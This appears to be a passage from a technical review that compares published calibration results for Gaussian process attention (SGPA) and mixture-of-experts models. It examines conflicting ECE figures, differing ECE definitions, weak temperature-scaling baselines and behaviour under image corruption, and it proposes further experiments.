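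| Comments on groups | Ordinary mixture | 86.6% | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Comments on groups | Experts calibrated separately | 86.6% | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| Comments on groups | Reweighted training | 86.8% | 0.037 | 0.029 |

Calibrating the experts separately helped only a little, as the theory predicts, and reweighted training helped a lot. But a single network, which has no router, was about as badly calibrated as the ordinary mixture, so routing can't explain most of the error in these tests. Reweighting may work mainly by making the model less confident on hard examples, which might help a single network just as much. The main comparison doesn't test this, because it doesn't include a single network with reweighted training.

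Reweighting helped on ambiguous images, but it raised the ECE on all the CIFAR-10H images together from 0.055 to 0.090. A second version reweights only examples where the experts disagree or the mixture does worse than its best expert. Its ECE was 0.013 on all the images and 0.122 on the ambiguous ones.

Wong and colleagues expect the problem to persist in larger models, and perhaps to get worse, because more experts allow more combinations, but they haven't tested this. In large language models, the experts usually sit inside the transformer blocks and output vectors rather than probabilities, and later layers process the result before a single softmax. The proof for averaged probabilities doesn't directly cover this design.

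## What the published numbers show side by side

Three of the later papers on Gaussian process attention use Chen and Li's sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA) as a baseline, so the table lists up to four sets of scores for the same method. Chen and Li report scores on corrupted images separately for each of five severity levels, and the table shows the average over all five.

| Test | Measure | Chen and Li | Chen and colleagues | Bui and colleagues | Mahfoozi and colleagues |
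|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Accuracy | 88.8% | 88.4% | – | – |
| IMDB | NLL | 0.28 | 0.34 | – | – |
| IMDB | ECE | 0.022 | 0.055 | – | – |
| CoLA | MCC | 27.2 | 26.2 | 28.8 | – |
| CoLA | NLL | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | – |
| CoLA | ECE | 0.208 | 0.165 | 0.257 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 77.9% | – | – | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 0.70 | – | – | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.059 | – | – | 0.025 |
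| CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy | 60.2% | – | 59.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10-C | NLL | 1.59 | – | 2.63 | – |
| CIFAR-10-C | ECE | 0.171 | – | 0.487 | – |
| CIFAR-100-C | Accuracy | 33.5% | – | 33.1% | – |
| CIFAR-100-C | NLL | 5.45 | – | 7.76 | – |

The accuracies mostly agree. The calibration errors often don't, and only some of the conflicts have an obvious cause.

### Differences in set-up

The gap in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 77.9% against 66.5%, probably comes from the training set-up. Both networks have five layers, four heads and vectors of length 128, but Chen and Li cut each image into 64 patches and Mahfoozi and colleagues into 256. Chen and Li also trained a network with kernel attention for 100 passes through the data, used its weights to initialise SGPA, and trained SGPA for 500 more. A rerun from random weights could easily be less accurate.

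But SGPA also went from 3.5 points more accurate than softmax attention in Chen and Li's experiments to 5 points less accurate in the later ones. A harder set-up that lowered every method's accuracy equally would not have changed their ranking.

The IMDB conflict is more puzzling. Chen and colleagues reran SGPA with the same one-layer design, batch size and number of passes as Chen and Li, but with a different learning-rate schedule. The two accuracies are within half a point of each other, but the calibration results conflict. In the original experiments, SGPA's ECE was 0.022, less than half of kernel attention's 0.052. In the rerun it was 0.055, worse than the standard transformer's 0.040. The rerun's ECE had a standard deviation of only 0.005 over five runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the conflict.

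On CoLA, the reduction in ECE from SGPA varies less between papers than the ECE itself. SGPA lowered the ECE by 5.7 points relative to kernel attention in the original paper and by 7.4 points relative to the standard transformer in the rerun by Chen and colleagues, while the absolute values range from 0.165 to 0.257. This nine-point spread is too large to be sampling noise, since Chen and Li's test sets hold 1,816 sentences each, enough to measure one run's accuracy to within about a point.

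The table leaves out one set of scores because it seems to contain no new runs. In their comparison of training times on the CIFAR datasets, Chen and colleagues give accuracies and NLLs for SGPA that equal Chen and Li's after rounding, with error bars half as wide. Chen and Li report two standard errors, which would account for the halving. Chen and colleagues describe another row as a canonical transformer with softmax attention, but its figures match Chen and Li's results for kernel attention (78.1% on CIFAR-10), not softmax attention (74.4%). If they did copy the figures, the NLL of 1.34 they give for a standard transformer comes from a network with kernel attention.

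### The same accuracy with worse probabilities

On corrupted images, Bui and colleagues reproduced SGPA's accuracy almost exactly but not its NLL. On CIFAR-10-C, they measured an NLL of 2.63 for SGPA, no better than the 2.59 they measured for kernel attention, which has no variance. Chen and Li's results for SGPA average 1.59. On CIFAR-100-C, Bui and colleagues measured 7.76 for SGPA, close to the 7.87 for kernel attention in Chen and Li's results.

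SGPA's variance seems to have had almost no effect in the image reruns. A general fault in the reruns is less likely, because the CoLA rerun had a slightly better NLL than the original. The two groups may have averaged over different sets of corruptions, but that would probably have changed the accuracy too.

### Two definitions of ECE

In the conference version of their paper, Chen and Li computed the ECE by comparing the predicted probabilities with the labels for all classes. In the updated version, they recomputed it for the top class only, which is the usual definition and the one used for the figures above. The notice in their code repository about all classes fits the conference version.

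With many classes, it makes a large difference whether the error is measured for the top class or averaged over all classes. Suppose a ten-class model overestimates the probability of its top class by 6 points on average. Its other nine probabilities are then too low by 6 points in total. The average error over all ten classes is (6 + 6)/10 = 1.2 points, a fifth of the error for the top class.

One ECE value in the updated paper seems not to have been recomputed. Chen and Li report an ECE of 0.0119 for an SGPA model with 16 global inducing points per head, and 0.0589 for their main model, which has 32 points, the same accuracy and a slightly better NLL. A fifth of 0.0589 is 0.0118, so these values are not good evidence that halving the number of inducing points makes SGPA five times better calibrated.

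With two classes, the definitions give the same value. If one probability is 6 points too high, the other is 6 points too low, and the average error is still 6 points. The change in definition therefore can't explain the conflicting numbers on IMDB and CoLA, which each have two classes.

### The largest possible overconfidence

Confidence can't exceed 1, so the gap in an overconfident bin can't exceed the bin's share of wrong answers. If every bin is overconfident, averaging over the bins gives

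ECE ≤ 1 − accuracy

The limit also holds for averages over several corruptions, because it holds for each of them.

ECE can exceed the limit only if some bins are underconfident. At an accuracy of 59.7%, Bui and colleagues report an ECE of 0.487 for SGPA, which is 0.084 over the limit. A model could produce these figures by classifying a quarter of the images with a confidence of 0.66 and getting all of them right, then classifying the rest with complete certainty and getting only 46% right. It would be very strange for a trained classifier to behave this way.

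The older definition of the ECE, which averages over all ten classes, can't give a value of 0.487 at any accuracy. The ten predicted probabilities sum to 1 and so do the ten labels, so they can differ by at most 2 in total, or an average of 0.2 per class. Bui and colleagues may have used this definition, since the conference was in 2024, a year after Chen and Li's paper, but that would make the figure harder to explain.

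Summing the errors over the classes, without dividing by ten, would roughly double the usual ECE. Half of SGPA's 0.487 is 0.24, which is believable because every model with an NLL between 2.3 and 2.9 in Chen and Li's results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images had an ECE between 0.22 and 0.34. However, Bui and colleagues' figure of 0.292 for kernel attention is already in that range, so the doubling would have to affect SGPA's result but not kernel attention's. A recording error is just as possible. Bui and colleagues have published their code, so rerunning SGPA and computing the top-class ECE from its predictions would settle the question.

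Some of Chen and Li's own figures also exceed the limit, most of them for softmax attention. On clean CIFAR-10 images, softmax attention has an ECE of 0.270 at 74.4% accuracy without data augmentation. With augmentation, its ECE is 0.153, still about 0.04 over the limit after the recomputation. The last-layer Laplace approximation exceeds the limit on IMDB, with an ECE of 0.191 at 88.2% accuracy, but underconfidence is a plausible cause. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 0.69 would have this ECE and an NLL only slightly above the reported 0.44. The ECEs for kernel attention, SGPA, dropout and SNGP stay within the limit wherever Chen and Li report accuracy, so comparisons among these methods are safer.

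### The temperature baseline

Gaussian process attention often compares well with temperature scaling in these papers because temperature scaling reduces expected calibration error (ECE) so little. The table gives the ECE before and after scaling.

| Data | Chen and Li | Chen and colleagues | Mahfoozi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.052 → 0.052 | 0.040 → 0.011 | – |
| CoLA | – | 0.238 → 0.190 | – |
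| CIFAR-10 | 0.208 → 0.136 | 0.129 → 0.095 | 0.065 → 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 0.041 → 0.033 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.406 → 0.277 | 0.310 → 0.174 | – |
| CIFAR-100, with augmentation | 0.107 → 0.030 | – | – |

A fitted temperature usually leaves one or two points of calibration error on data similar to the calibration set, as in the experiments of Guo et al. and Hekler et al.

Chen and Li's IMDB result for temperature scaling can't come from a normal fit. The accuracy, NLL and ECE after scaling match the uncorrected values to four decimal places, averaged over five different splits of the data. This would require the best temperature to be almost exactly 1 on every split, but the network was miscalibrated by five points, and Chen and colleagues easily improved the calibration of a very similar one. Either the fit never moved from a starting value of 1, or someone copied the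 row above.

On the CIFAR datasets, the temperatures changed the scores, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a two-class model gives every answer a confidence of 0.98 and is right 80% of the time. The best temperature is 2.8, which reduces the ECE from 0.18 to zero. If the optimiser stops at 1.5, the confidence is still 0.93 and the ECE is 0.13, so 72% of the calibration error remains. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, 65% of the calibration error remained in Chen and Li's experiments, and 74% in those of Chen and colleagues.

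An optimiser that stops early does the least harm when the right temperature is close to its starting value. Chen and Li's augmented networks, which were much less overconfident before scaling, fit this pattern. After temperature scaling, their NLL matched that of the last-layer Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 (0.455) and was slightly better on CIFAR-100. Without augmentation, the Laplace approximation was clearly better on CIFAR-10, with an NLL of 0.72 against 0.83 for temperature scaling.

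Alternatively, a badly overfitted network may have some confidences too high and others too low, which no single temperature can fix. The Laplace approximation could do better because it adjusts each input separately. An incomplete fit still seems more likely, given the IMDB row and the size of the remaining errors. Plotting the validation NLL against the temperature would show which explanation is right, and takes almost no computation.

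Chen and Li fitted temperatures only to kernel attention, although softmax attention was the obvious candidate. With augmentation, softmax attention was their most accurate model on clean CIFAR-10 images, but its NLL was 0.61, against 0.45 for SGPA. Its probabilities had a lot of room for improvement, because giving every top choice the same confidence, equal to the network's accuracy, and splitting the rest equally among the other classes would score 0.59.

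### Sampling without a Gaussian process

SGPA differs from kernel attention in two ways that could improve calibration: it has a Gaussian process variance, and it averages ten random predictions. Monte Carlo dropout also averages ten random predictions, so it gives some idea of what the Gaussian process adds. These are Chen and Li's ECEs without augmentation:

| Data | Kernel attention | Dropout | SGPA | Share of SGPA's gain that dropout achieves |
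|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.208 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.406 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 97% |
| IMDB | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 77% |
| CoLA | 0.264 | 0.211 | 0.208 | 93% |

With augmentation, dropout achieved 89% of the gain on CIFAR-10 and had a lower ECE than SGPA on CIFAR-100 (0.023 against 0.036). SGPA had a better NLL in all four rows of the table, most clearly on CIFAR-10 (0.70 against 0.78). But dropout needs no new kind of attention, and it classified a batch of 200 CIFAR-10 images in 0.23 seconds, while SGPA took 0.99 seconds.

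The results for dropout also differ between papers. Dropout reduced ECE on CIFAR-10 by 62% in Chen and Li's experiments, but by only 3% in those of Chen and colleagues and about 2% in those of Mahfoozi and colleagues. SNGP also gave a large gain in Chen and Li's experiments but hardly any in those of Mahfoozi and colleagues. Chen and Li's networks were far more overconfident to start with, and methods that add randomness may help such networks most. If so, SGPA's gains would also depend on how badly the baseline had overfitted.

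### From clean images to the worst corruption

A method can have a low ECE on corrupted images because its ECE was already low on clean ones, or because its confidence falls along with its accuracy as the images get worse. Only the second is resistance to distribution shift. To separate the two, the table compares Chen and Li's CIFAR-10 models on clean images and on images at corruption severity 5.

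| Method | Clean | Severity 5 | Rise | Clean, augmented | Severity 5, augmented | Rise, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel attention | 0.208 | 0.436 | 0.227 | 0.041 | 0.209 | 0.168 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.283 | 0.203 | 0.012 | 0.155 | 0.142 |
| SNGP | 0.075 | 0.272 | 0.198 | 0.008 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.071 | 0.267 | 0.196 | 0.028 | 0.163 | 0.136 |
| SGPA | 0.059 | 0.256 | 0.197 | 0.009 | 0.142 | 0.134 |
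| Deep ensemble | 0.050 | 0.217 | 0.166 | 0.008 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| Ensemble of SGPA models | 0.018 | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.007 | 0.120 | 0.113 |

Without augmentation, SGPA's ECE at severity 5 is 0.179 lower than kernel attention's. It is already 0.149 lower on clean images, which accounts for five sixths of that advantage. With augmentation, the difference on clean images accounts for about half.

The rest of the advantage is a smaller rise, which SGPA shares with every other method in the table. The four single-model methods have rises between 0.196 and 0.203 without augmentation, and between 0.129 and 0.142 with it. SGPA barely differs from dropout, which doesn't account for distance from the training data. The difference should be larger if the variance inside attention helped the model detect unfamiliar images.

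Lower initial confidence may be enough to explain the smaller rise. Suppose corruption shrinks the gap between two logits from 4 to 3. Confidence then drops from 0.982 to 0.953, about 3 points. At a temperature of 2, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5 and confidence drops from 0.881 to 0.818, about 6 points. A fixed temperature therefore makes confidence fall more under corruption, without using any information about which images are unfamiliar.

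Even so, confidence falls far too little to match the loss of accuracy. Assuming nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, SGPA's average confidence fell by about 10 points without augmentation, while its accuracy fell by 30. Kernel attention's average confidence fell by about 7 points.

On CIFAR-100, SGPA shows no resistance to shift by this measure. Its ECE rose by 0.223 without augmentation and 0.176 with it, slightly more than kernel attention's in both cases (0.215 and 0.173). SNGP's rose by only 0.161 and 0.118. SNGP also lost less accuracy, but that doesn't fully explain its smaller rise in ECE. With augmentation, the rise in ECE was 46% of the fall in accuracy for SNGP and 57% for SGPA. This is a point in favour of Gaussian processes on the last layer, although SNGP was less accurate on clean images by at least five points.

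Rises in ECE need careful interpretation when a model starts out underconfident. The augmented deep ensemble had an ECE of 0.057 on clean CIFAR-100 images, 0.036 at severity 1 and 0.144 at severity 5. Its ECE fell at first, probably because its confidence had been too low and accuracy dropped towards it. If so, the rise from clean images to severity 5 understates how much more accuracy fell than confidence.

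Results in the other papers are similar. In the experiments of Mahfoozi and colleagues, ECE rose by 0.144 for both the standard transformer and SNGP, by 0.136 for SGPA and by 0.114 for random-feature attention. Among the attention methods, random-feature attention shows the best sign of real resistance, because its ECE rose least even though it lost the most accuracy. Chen and colleagues averaged over all severities of CIFAR-10-C. ECE rose by 0.119 for the standard transformer, by 0.114 for their own method, KEP-SVGP, and by only 0.054 for a last-layer Laplace approximation, with nearly the same loss of accuracy.

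SGPA's accuracy on corrupted images also looks better against kernel attention than against softmax attention. Without augmentation, softmax attention was less accurate than SGPA on clean CIFAR-10 images (74.4% against 77.9%) but more accurate at corruption severity 5 (53.5% against 48.3%). With augmentation, softmax attention's lead over SGPA grew from 4 points on clean images to 8 at severity 5. Chen and Li's claim that SGPA improves calibration on corrupted images without hurting accuracy rests on a comparison with kernel attention, which loses accuracy faster than the softmax attention that most transformers use.

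SGPA is also weak at detecting photographs of house numbers. Chen and Li rank it above kernel attention at detecting out-of-distribution images, averaged over six tests, but without augmentation it was worse at detecting house numbers. Its AUROC was 0.720 against kernel attention's 0.748 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.645 against 0.673 for CIFAR-100. SGPA also did badly on house numbers when Dao and colleagues retested it.

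### Comparisons still to run

None of the four papers reports the experiments that would best separate the effect of the Gaussian process from that of lower confidence:

1. Fit a temperature to softmax attention on clean validation images, check that the fit has converged, and test the result at every severity of CIFAR-10-C. The trained networks already exist, so this needs only predictions.
2. Fit a temperature to SGPA and random-feature attention as well, and compare the scaled models on corrupted images. Chen and colleagues combined KEP-SVGP with temperature scaling, but only on ordinary IMDB reviews.
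3. Take a trained SGPA model and replace its variance with a constant that gives the same ECE on clean images. If the ECE on corrupted images stays the same, the variance isn't responding to unfamiliar inputs.
4. Train SGPA, KEP-SVGP, correlated attention and random-feature attention with the same patches, augmentation and schedule, and publish the predicted probabilities so that others can compute the ECE by one definition.
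5. Give each method the same total training time, so that a single SGPA model competes with an ensemble of standard transformers.
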